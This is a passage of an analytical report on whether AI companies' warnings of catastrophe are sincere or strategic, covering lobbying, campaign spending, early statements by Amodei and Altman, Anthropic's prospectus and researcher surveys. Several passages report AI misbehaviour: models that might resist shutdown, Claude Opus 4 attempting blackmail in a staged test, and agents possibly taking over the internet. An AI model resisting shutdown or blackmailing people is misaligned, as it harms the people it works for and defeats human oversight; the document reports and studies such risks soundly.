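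Sincere concern best explains Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban, because the ban would have relieved the company of duties without requiring anything in return. It also explains Anthropic's early support for SB 53 and OpenAI's support for audits in Illinois well, although both companies could easily afford to comply. Concern and a wish to forestall stricter regulation explain OpenAI's requests for tougher rules in August and September 2026 about equally well, since the requests followed serious incidents that had made some regulation more likely.

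In these disputes, the frontier developers asked for narrower coverage, lighter duties or rules for the largest laboratories. None publicly asked for a safety law to reach smaller firms. A company that wanted regulation to keep small competitors out would ask legislators to lower the thresholds or drop the exemptions.

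## Lobbying money, access and measured influence

Industry employs most of the lobbyists who work on AI policy and meets the people who write the rules more often than its critics do. Researchers have documented many attempts by AI companies to influence those rules, but have had much less success measuring the results. Most of the attempts they describe sought weaker rules, and few relied on warnings of catastrophe.

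### What the companies spend

Federal filings show that OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Google spent more than $10 million in both 2024 and 2025. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 but several million dollars in 2025, when it was fighting export controls. Meta, whose leaders dismiss the risk of extinction, spent the most, with about $24 million in 2024 and $26 million in 2025.

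These totals are a poor guide to what a company wanted. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a company to report each quarter how much it spent, who lobbied for it, which bills or subjects they discussed and which chambers or agencies they contacted. The company does not have to name the officials it met, say which side of a bill it took or break down its spending by subject. Meta's total therefore includes its lobbying on privacy and children's safety.

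The act also lets companies leave out advertising, grants to research groups, campaign donations and lobbying of state governments, which have passed most AI safety laws. An employee who spends less than a fifth of her time lobbying does not have to register. Some companies report under the tax code's broader definition of lobbying, so the reported totals are not strictly comparable.

Trade associations file separately, and a company can support a bill in its own name while its association opposes it. The policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* thought that associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI and that their largest members might have the most control over them. The paper also cites press reports that many companies which support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, a difference the filings would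 not reveal.

According to figures from the consumer group Public Citizen, which the same paper quotes, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of those active in 2023. In Brussels that year, 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered were with industry.

### Access to the people who write the rules

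In late May 2026 the ITI Institute, a technology industry non-profit, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The institute's parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that wants Congress to override state AI laws.

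Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their draft federal law, which would have blocked new state AI rules for three years. The council praised it. The draft was 269 pages long, so its sponsors must have written most of it before the trip, although the timing looks suspicious. It also required outside safety audits twice a year, whereas the council and its members had been lobbying for voluntary standards, as Shaw notes. A trip like this is more likely to help the council later, when a committee is choosing between amendments and an aide remembers whom to call. That benefit was limited in this case too, because by November Trahan had rewritten the bill to let stricter state laws stand.

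Companies also hire people who already know the legislators. One of the interviewed experts recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Two others independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. France did argue for lighter rules, but it had one promising AI company and might have done so without his lobbying.

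Hearings give companies a more public kind of access. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Altman made his licence proposal at the first of these hearings. But the senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, academics who shared the companies' fears without selling a frontier model, and they devoted the last hearing to former insiders, several of whom criticized the companies they had left. The senators therefore had some of the independent witnesses they needed on whether the danger was real, but far fewer on what a rule would cost a small competitor.

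The most valuable access may belong to Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has played down the danger. Lau and colleagues report that Huang cultivated a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China. They also cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

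### Campaign money on opposing sides

In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote what AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, calls "industry-friendly policies". Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that started that August with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. The group wants one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups, including one for California, to support friendly candidates in state elections.

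Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded the group, later criticized the Obernolte–Trahan draft for overriding state laws.

Meta and OpenAI's president paid to resist state regulation, while Anthropic paid to support politicians who wanted more of it. If safety laws clearly protected all the established companies, they would probably have spent their money on the same side. The split is evidence against the idea that frontier developers are acting as a cartel and using fear to obtain regulation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Anthropic alone has such a plan, though the laws its allies favour would give it little advantage over rivals as large as Meta.

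The donation is modest evidence that Anthropic is sincere. Helping to elect legislators who may regulate the company costs more than signing a statement, and it antagonizes a well-funded opponent. But $20 million is only 0.03 per cent of annual revenue of $65 billion, and if Anthropic expects regulation anyway, the donation could also win it goodwill among the people who will decide how strict a federal law is.

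OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Brockman gave his own money, and an executive may disagree with his company. OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act in June 2026, months after the group he helped to finance had targeted the Act's sponsor for defeat. OpenAI may have come to accept the Act while Brockman, its president, still preferred federal rules. A company could also benefit from a reputation for supporting safety laws while a separate group discouraged politicians from writing them. Brockman's donations don't show which explanation is right, but OpenAI could have made its view clearer by publicly asking the group to stop opposing the sponsor.

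People can agree that AI might cause a catastrophe and still disagree about who should prevent it. Someone might fear AI but also fear a law that slows American companies, because they think China would build dangerous systems more carelessly. People who concede the risk are therefore not committed to any particular bill, but if they oppose every available one, they should offer the public an alternative.

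The November elections went badly for politicians who wanted to leave the industry alone. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they took six governorships from Republicans, giving them most of the country's governors for the first time since 2011. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidates. The question combined the two subjects, so some of those voters may have been worried about electricity bills and had no opinion on the risk of extinction.

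A campaign group's record of wins does not show how much its money achieved. More than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually succeed, so a group that backed 20 of them could expect at least 18 victories even if it spent nothing. Groups on both sides could also improve their records by supporting candidates who were already ahead. The effect of spending would be easier to see in close primaries, where fewer people vote and many voters have never heard of the candidates. Spending can also affect legislation without changing an election result, if a legislator who has watched a group spend millions against a colleague drops her own bill.

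### What experts and news reports describe

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. In interviews lasting 40 to 60 minutes, they first described what various companies wanted from policy, then looked at a list of ways to influence it and said which mattered most. Besides agenda-setting and direct advocacy, interviewees raised the funding of academic research in ten interviews and officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives in seven. They named donations and gifts as an important channel in only four.

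Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said that companies were not yet trying to do this because they had not turned their models into a successful business, a reason that no longer holds. Another said that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the training itself is the barrier, a reason that holds up much better today. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. California's SB 53 fits that description for Anthropic, though the smallest competitors are exempt.

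AIAL used 100 news articles instead of interviews. Its researchers took 25 from a collection they had shared among themselves and sampled 75 from Reuters coverage of AI policy between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article and marked which of 27 mechanisms it described, including lobbying, private meetings, jobs for former officials, and "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety while doing little about it. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list.

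Agreement was poor at first. The two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. Discussion corrected plain mistakes, but other readers might have produced a different list. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection and 3 per cent of the Reuters sample.

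Some of the mechanisms have little to do with capturing a regulator. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common group was ignoring or stretching existing laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. A company that trains a model on pirated books may profit from breaking the law without changing it or influencing anyone who enforces it. The 249 cases therefore cover much more than critics of Altman and Amodei usually mean by capture.

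The study is more useful for learning what companies argue. Its researchers described, in their own words, any argument in an article that served to justify industry influence, then grouped them into 11 types. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Others included competitiveness, the national interest and the claim that legislators do not understand technology, but none of the 11 was that AI might cause a catastrophe.

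That is some evidence against the idea that the industry relies mainly on fear for political influence. It would be stronger if the researchers had looked for appeals to fear. Their list has an entry for companies that play down risks but none for companies that exaggerate them, so someone classifying the articles might have put an alarming statement under hype or ethics washing, or passed over it. The latest articles also predate Amodei's call to slow down by 18 months. Still, the articles cover the first global summit on AI safety, in late 2023, when executives often talked about extinction.

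### Evidence in public comments

Companies could also influence rules by knowing more than the regulator. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and must consider them before deciding. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" to describe how well-resourced companies can gain control of this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can absorb.

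Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments and discarded form letters, duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a hand-labelled sample, the model identified 81 to 90 per cent of the sources, depending on citation style. The table compares comments of equal length, with businesses set at 1.

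| Who commented | All sources cited | Research articles cited |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |

The table shows the opposite of what we would expect if businesses were overwhelming regulators with research. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

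Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Of the 779 organizations and people who commented, 38 made more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

But a company can have an advantage without citing research. If a frontier developer says that a test would take its engineers six months, an agency may have no way to check, and a university that cites 30 papers about testing cannot contradict it. The business category also covers firms of every kind, so we can learn little from it about the few frontier developers. Tran and colleagues also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals have not led to one.

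The earlier research they review is divided on that question. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of the time an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups only to reject what they asked for. Love thinks agencies do this to protect themselves in court. Counting how often a regulator mentions a company would therefore exaggerate the company's power.

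### Why AI safety rules may be easy to capture

According to *Law Proofing the Future*, *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, a 2025 article by Thomas Metcalf in *AI & Society*, gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: companies know more than regulators, the technology changes quickly, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Metcalf's reasons for expecting capture reinforce one another. An agency that has learned to test one generation of models must soon learn to test the next, and the people who could teach it mostly work for the developers or hope to. Rules about catastrophe are probably more exposed to capture than other AI rules. A legislator can judge a deepfake by watching it, but she needs tests that few people can run to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Her ignorance would help a company that wanted to exaggerate the danger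 as much as one that wanted to hide it. Metcalf's reasons therefore explain why capture is likely, but not whether the captured rule would be too strict or too weak.

Ball doubts that the companies would use a regulator to shut out competitors. He observes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for that kind of protection in recent decades, and that large firms have more often used existing rules to their advantage. He wrote this in April 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic asked for compulsory national rules, but their requests on particular bills since then have mostly supported his view.

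He worries more about capture by other groups than by AI companies. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and many other professionals, and a central AI regulator would give them somewhere to lobby. A bar association, for example, might persuade the regulator that only a licensed lawyer's software can safely draft a will, and this form of capture would harm AI companies.

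### Telling influence from coincidence

Interviews and news reports are good evidence that companies tried to influence a policy, but they rarely show that the policy would have been different without that effort. It is also hard to show that a policy went against the public interest, because the experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve.

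A company's record of successes can be a misleading measure of its influence, because about 88 per cent of the AI bills that states introduced in 2025 did not become law that year. A company that opposed bills at random would have seemed to win nearly nine times out of ten. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, and he did, but he objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which was not their complaint. He may also have had reasons he did not state.

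The effect of donations is also hard to measure. According to AIAL, Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, many times what any AI company spends on lobbying in a year. Trump's Justice Department later sued over the same Colorado law as Musk's company xAI did. But the administration generally opposed state AI laws, so it might well have sued even if Musk had given nothing.

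Lobbying failures are easier to interpret than successes. The House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but only one senator voted to keep it, despite lobbying by four of the richest companies in the world.

The best evidence of influence comes from comparing drafts of a bill before and after a company's request, especially when the legislator explains the change. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, had one of the clearest successes by this standard when Senator Wiener weakened SB 1047 to meet its concerns.

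## What company leaders said earlier, in private and under legal liability

Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superhuman AI in 2013, eight years before he co-founded Anthropic. Sam Altman called it a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Many researchers with no AI product to sell share the fear. The two men are therefore very unlikely to have invented the danger to help their companies. These facts are much weaker evidence about whether the companies now exaggerate the danger or time their warnings for effect. Anthropic's share prospectus adds little on either point, even though the law punishes false statements in it.

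### Amodei before Anthropic

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined a strategy discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making superhuman AI safe. The other participants were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript with a summary of the disagreements.

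Amodei was there largely as a critic. Karnofsky opened by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy. Yudkowsky described an AI that aims to maximize the number of smiling faces and so fills the universe with them, without making anyone happy. Amodei and Steinhardt found that type of failure implausible. They also thought it fairly plausible that someone could build an AI that only answers questions, and that examining its internal state would not be too hard. In the transcript that MIRI released, Amodei doubted that an AI containing opaque perception software "would necessarily be dangerous". But when Yudkowsky said that an error in a system's self-modifying part could twist its future purpose, Amodei answered, "Right, clearly." Thirteen years later, self-improving AI was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

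Alexander cites this conversation as evidence that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. That is an overstatement, because in MIRI's summary, Amodei takes the subject seriously but argues that some of the fears were mistaken.

By July 2017 Amodei sounded more worried. He then worked at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit with nothing to sell. In an interview with the careers podcast 80,000 Hours, which Alexander quotes, he said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety to be first, and he hoped to persuade them to cooperate. His salary now depended on safety work, so Andreessen would have discounted his opinion, but the 2013 transcript shows that Amodei cared about the subject before he had such a job.

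An invented example shows how much this early record should count. Suppose, as before, that a company leader is equally likely to be a believer who ignores gain, a believer who adjusts his warnings for it, or a non-believer. Suppose too that either type of believer had a 30 per cent chance of discussing the danger seriously before he could profit from it, and a non-believer a 3 per cent chance. If the record shows that he did discuss it, the probability that he is a believer rises from 67 to 95 per cent. But the two types of believer remain equally likely, at 48 per cent each, because someone who began adjusting his warnings for gain only after he had a company would have left the same early record.

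Amodei's alarm has also grown. AI became far more capable between 2013 and 2026, which could explain the change, but his financial stake in AI grew from nothing to billions of dollars over the same period. His early statements show that he was concerned before he had that stake, but not why his concern grew.

### Altman before OpenAI

In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he called on governments to regulate it. He wanted companies to periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and he suggested requiring a person to approve each step taken by software that improves itself.

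Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency was thus consistent with views he held before he had a company that licensing could protect. His 2025 testimony that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" is harder to explain as a long-held belief.

The posts are weaker evidence than Amodei's conversation because Altman was soon planning an AI laboratory. On 25 May 2015 he sent Elon Musk an email that became public when Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a project at Y Combinator that would give the technology to the world through a non-profit and, if the project succeeded, pay its staff as a startup would. He added that they would "aggressively support all regulation".

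Altman's promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than its privacy suggests, because Musk had publicly compared building AI to summoning a demon, and anyone who wanted his money and support had a reason to sound worried. If a believer would have written the posts and the email with probability 0.2, and a non-believer who hoped to start a laboratory with probability 0.05, the ratio is 4. That is much lower than the 10 for Amodei's conversation, but still much higher than the ratio for a warning from a company already selling AI.

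### What they said to one another

Musk's lawsuit also brought out documents that point to other motives. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, emailed Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. In September 2017, during a struggle over who would control a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether building AI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. In his private notes from that year, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion.

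Sutskever's email is the most relevant of these to whether the warnings are strategic. It shows that OpenAI's leaders chose a public position partly for what they would gain from it. That position was openness, though, and Sutskever also had safety reasons for giving it up later. Brockman's question shows that he wanted to be rich. A person can want that and still fear AI, so the question hardly changes the odds that OpenAI's leaders believed their warnings. But it does make it more likely that money influenced what they did about the danger.

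The *New Yorker* reported a similar conflict in April 2026, in an article that Alexander quotes. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented executives with ideas for averting a "catastrophic" arms race, including a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. By Hedley's account, Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

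Hedley's version of Brockman's words calls for some caution, because he was recalling a conversation from about nine years earlier and has since campaigned against OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. The presentation is better evidence. It resembles the second and third steps of Amodei's 2026 plan, in which companies would agree on limits and governments would seek a treaty. Sacks calls that plan a cartel, but Amodei's adviser had put a version of it to executives in private, with no voters or investors listening, four years before Anthropic existed.

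Suppose the probability of promoting this plan inside OpenAI was 0.4 for a believer who never adjusts his proposals for gain, 0.2 for a believer who does, and 0.05 for a non-believer. Starting from the figures reached for the 2013 conversation, the chance that gain shapes Amodei's warnings then falls from 48 to 33 per cent. The true fall is probably smaller, because Amodei was an employee in 2017 and had much less to lose than Brockman if the company put cooperation ahead of winning. The episode is therefore only weak evidence of what he would do with a fortune at stake.

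Private documents are useful evidence because their authors were not addressing the public. But lawyers on each side of a lawsuit publicize the messages that help their client, and in this case they had years of correspondence to choose from. A few greedy or idealistic lines are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI's leaders usually talked about.

### The prospectus

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus with the SEC describing its business and the risks to investors. The State of AI, an industry newsletter, argued in September 2026 that existential risk had been an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and that the company would now have to state its beliefs in a document signed by its officers and directors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would word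 the possibility of ending civilization.

Anthropic published the filing on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus for Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse or weaponize advanced AI systems or let them operate with great autonomy. Anthropic also wrote that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

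CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warnings that models could resist being shut down, and that new models could inherit flaws from the models that helped build them, which were "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Securities law gives a company reasons both to tell the truth about these risks and to list too many of them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a prospectus that contains an important falsehood or omits something needed to keep it from being misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even an opinion can count as false if the company does not sincerely hold it. An executive who privately thought the danger of extinction was nonsense would therefore risk liability by signing a statement that the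 company believed in it.

But investors usually sue because a company hid a danger and the share price fell when the danger became known. Someone who bought shares despite an exaggerated warning has no such loss to claim. A company that lists a risk can also defend itself in later lawsuits by saying it warned investors. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include almost anything that might go wrong, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

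The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence that the company fears AI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But the risk section from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not widely seen as a comparable danger to humanity, is 50,400 words long.

Anthropic's list also covers many risks besides extinction, including Amodei's reputation and the Pentagon, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the list also includes the possibility that people will come to regard Claude as sentient and its work as "digital slavery". Listing a risk does not show that Anthropic's directors expect it to happen.

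The wording about extinction weakens the test further. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic wrote that concerns about such risks had been raised "both within our organization" and by outsiders such as researchers and regulators. Many headlines reported this as Anthropic telling investors that its technology could threaten humanity. The company's statement is true even if its directors don't share the concerns, so nobody could sue over it on the ground that they don't.

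The company could hardly have left catastrophe out of its prospectus. Six weeks earlier, its chief executive had published an essay warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. If the prospectus had not mentioned such dangers and one of them had then occurred, investors would have quoted the essay in court. After the essay, a sincere or an insincere company would almost certainly have listed catastrophe among its risks. If the probabilities are 0.98 for a sincere company and 0.95 for an insincere one, the likelihood ratio is 1.03, so the prospectus adds little evidence beyond the earlier warnings.

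### Louder in public than to investors

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, disagrees with the headlines. He thinks Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He says the filing mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and mostly treats getting models to do what people want as routine engineering.

The published extracts support him on the passive voice and on blackmail. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic presents blackmail as something that advanced future systems might do, though it had reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a staged test. Other passages are harder to reconcile with his reading. The company tells investors that the world's insurers might be unable to cover an accident, which does not look like an attempt to calm them. It also cites its recent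 cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

People at Anthropic speak more bluntly elsewhere. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", The State of AI reports. He put the chance above 10 per cent within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger was giving his own view in a post, whereas lawyers tone down a prospectus, so some difference is to be expected.

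If Anthropic had warned of extinction to impress investors with its technology, its most vivid warning should have been in the document written for them. The warning there was milder than the ones it gave elsewhere, which is evidence against that explanation. But Anthropic still described the danger differently to different audiences, and if it did so for gain, the milder warning was strategic too.

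Anthropic also used the danger to promote itself. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had created the company "in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and Anthropic promises in the filing to take a different approach from a typical company's. This is the advertisement for caution that Rolfes described. The letter shows that the warnings were commercially useful, but not that they depended on being useful, since a sincere founder would probably have written the same letter.

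Mowshowitz identifies a more serious tension. He describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company told investors that without it, Anthropic would lose to its rivals. In September, Amodei had given the same process as a reason for the industry to slow down. Amodei can hold both positions if he thinks the race is dangerous but one company can't leave it by itself. But investors were buying a share in the race while legislators were being asked to restrain it, and the two groups heard different halves of the argument.

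### Researchers with nothing to sell

If AI companies were the only ones who believed in the danger, we would have good reason to suspect that they believed it for profit. The best evidence that others believe in it comes from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The latest was published in September 2026, but the researchers surveyed had answered it in December 2024.

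Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes how AI Impacts ran its survey. The organisation emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these conferences. This makes the survey less useful for learning what the best-informed engineers think, but more useful for checking whether corporate motives explain the warnings.

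The main question asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording from the previous edition, which was the same. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, up from 5 per cent and 16.2 per cent a year earlier. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

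These are opinions about something that has never happened, and they may not be very stable. The typical answer in the survey was 2042 for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task, but 2098 for an even chance of every occupation being automated, though the two events sound almost the same. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the previous edition and regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the question about extinction does not specify how it would happen. Grace replies that it is worth having at least one survey of whether researchers take the risk seriously.

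With nine out of ten researchers not responding, the worried ones may have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can matter a great deal: people who attended a public event at Harvard on existential risk gave an average probability of about 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, commenting on the previous edition in the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. If that were true of the latest survey, the real share of researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more would be *s* in

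3*s* / (3*s* + 1 − *s*) = 0.51

which gives about 26 per cent. Even with such a strong bias, a quarter of the people who publish at the main AI conferences would see a substantial chance of catastrophe.

A larger survey by University College London is compatible with this, even though most of the more than 4,000 researchers who answered were not focused on extinction, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. According to Portfolio.hu, only 3 per cent named extinction as their main concern in an open question. Grace, in *FAQ*, points out that only 4 per cent of those invited to that survey responded. Someone can also put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents answered similarly. Of these, 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern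 in AI making false information easier to spread, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Researchers had also begun to worry before the companies' public campaign. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release, the median respondent to the first edition of the survey gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

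### Hinton, Bengio and the limits of agreement

The most prominent independent witnesses are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023 Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 50 per cent, according to Alexander. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports. Alexander says that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Bengio, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years until spring 2023, so he also knew the industry from inside.

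Others are less independent than they look. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano does not work for Anthropic, but he and Amodei made up OpenAI's entire safety team in 2017, so his agreement with Amodei partly reflects views they developed together. The survey respondents are more numerous and more scattered. They had also heard the companies' warnings by 2024, but the 2016 answers show that the warnings did not create the concern.

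Independent agreement affects the prior odds more than the likelihood ratio, because it shows how common the belief is among people who understand AI and have no frontier model to sell. The survey suggests starting with odds somewhere between 1 to 3 and even that an AI executive takes the danger seriously. A sceptic might have assumed that one in ten of these independent people did, and so started with odds of 1 to 9. Executives are not typical researchers, since some entered the business because they were worried about AI and others because they were not. But an executive who says he is afraid is reporting an opinion that is common in his field, so we don't need a corporate motive to explain how he came to hold it.

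A company can use warnings about AI strategically even if researchers agree that the danger is real. If half of all researchers privately gave extinction a 10 per cent chance, a company could still stress that risk when a bill was pending and leave it out when talking to customers.

The survey's respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. Asked what global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Far more of them, 72 per cent, favoured more research on AI safety. Amodei can therefore cite many researchers with no stake in Anthropic when he says that AI could cause a catastrophe. Far fewer support his proposal that companies should slow down together in response, which is also where his company's interests could influence him most.

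## What the companies gave up, and what they did not

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after safety failures and let outside evaluators into their offices. They gave up time and secrecy to do so, which is better evidence of sincerity than essays. But most of these acts followed accidents that would have pushed even a cynical company to act. In the same year Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, and OpenAI gave its evaluators much less access than Altman had promised.

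### When an act is good evidence

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed how people can prove something about themselves that others cannot see. In his example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker ½. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting those 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs a productive worker 0.75 and an unproductive worker 1.5, so only the productive worker studies. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups.

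The same condition applies to AI companies. An act separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if

cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere company

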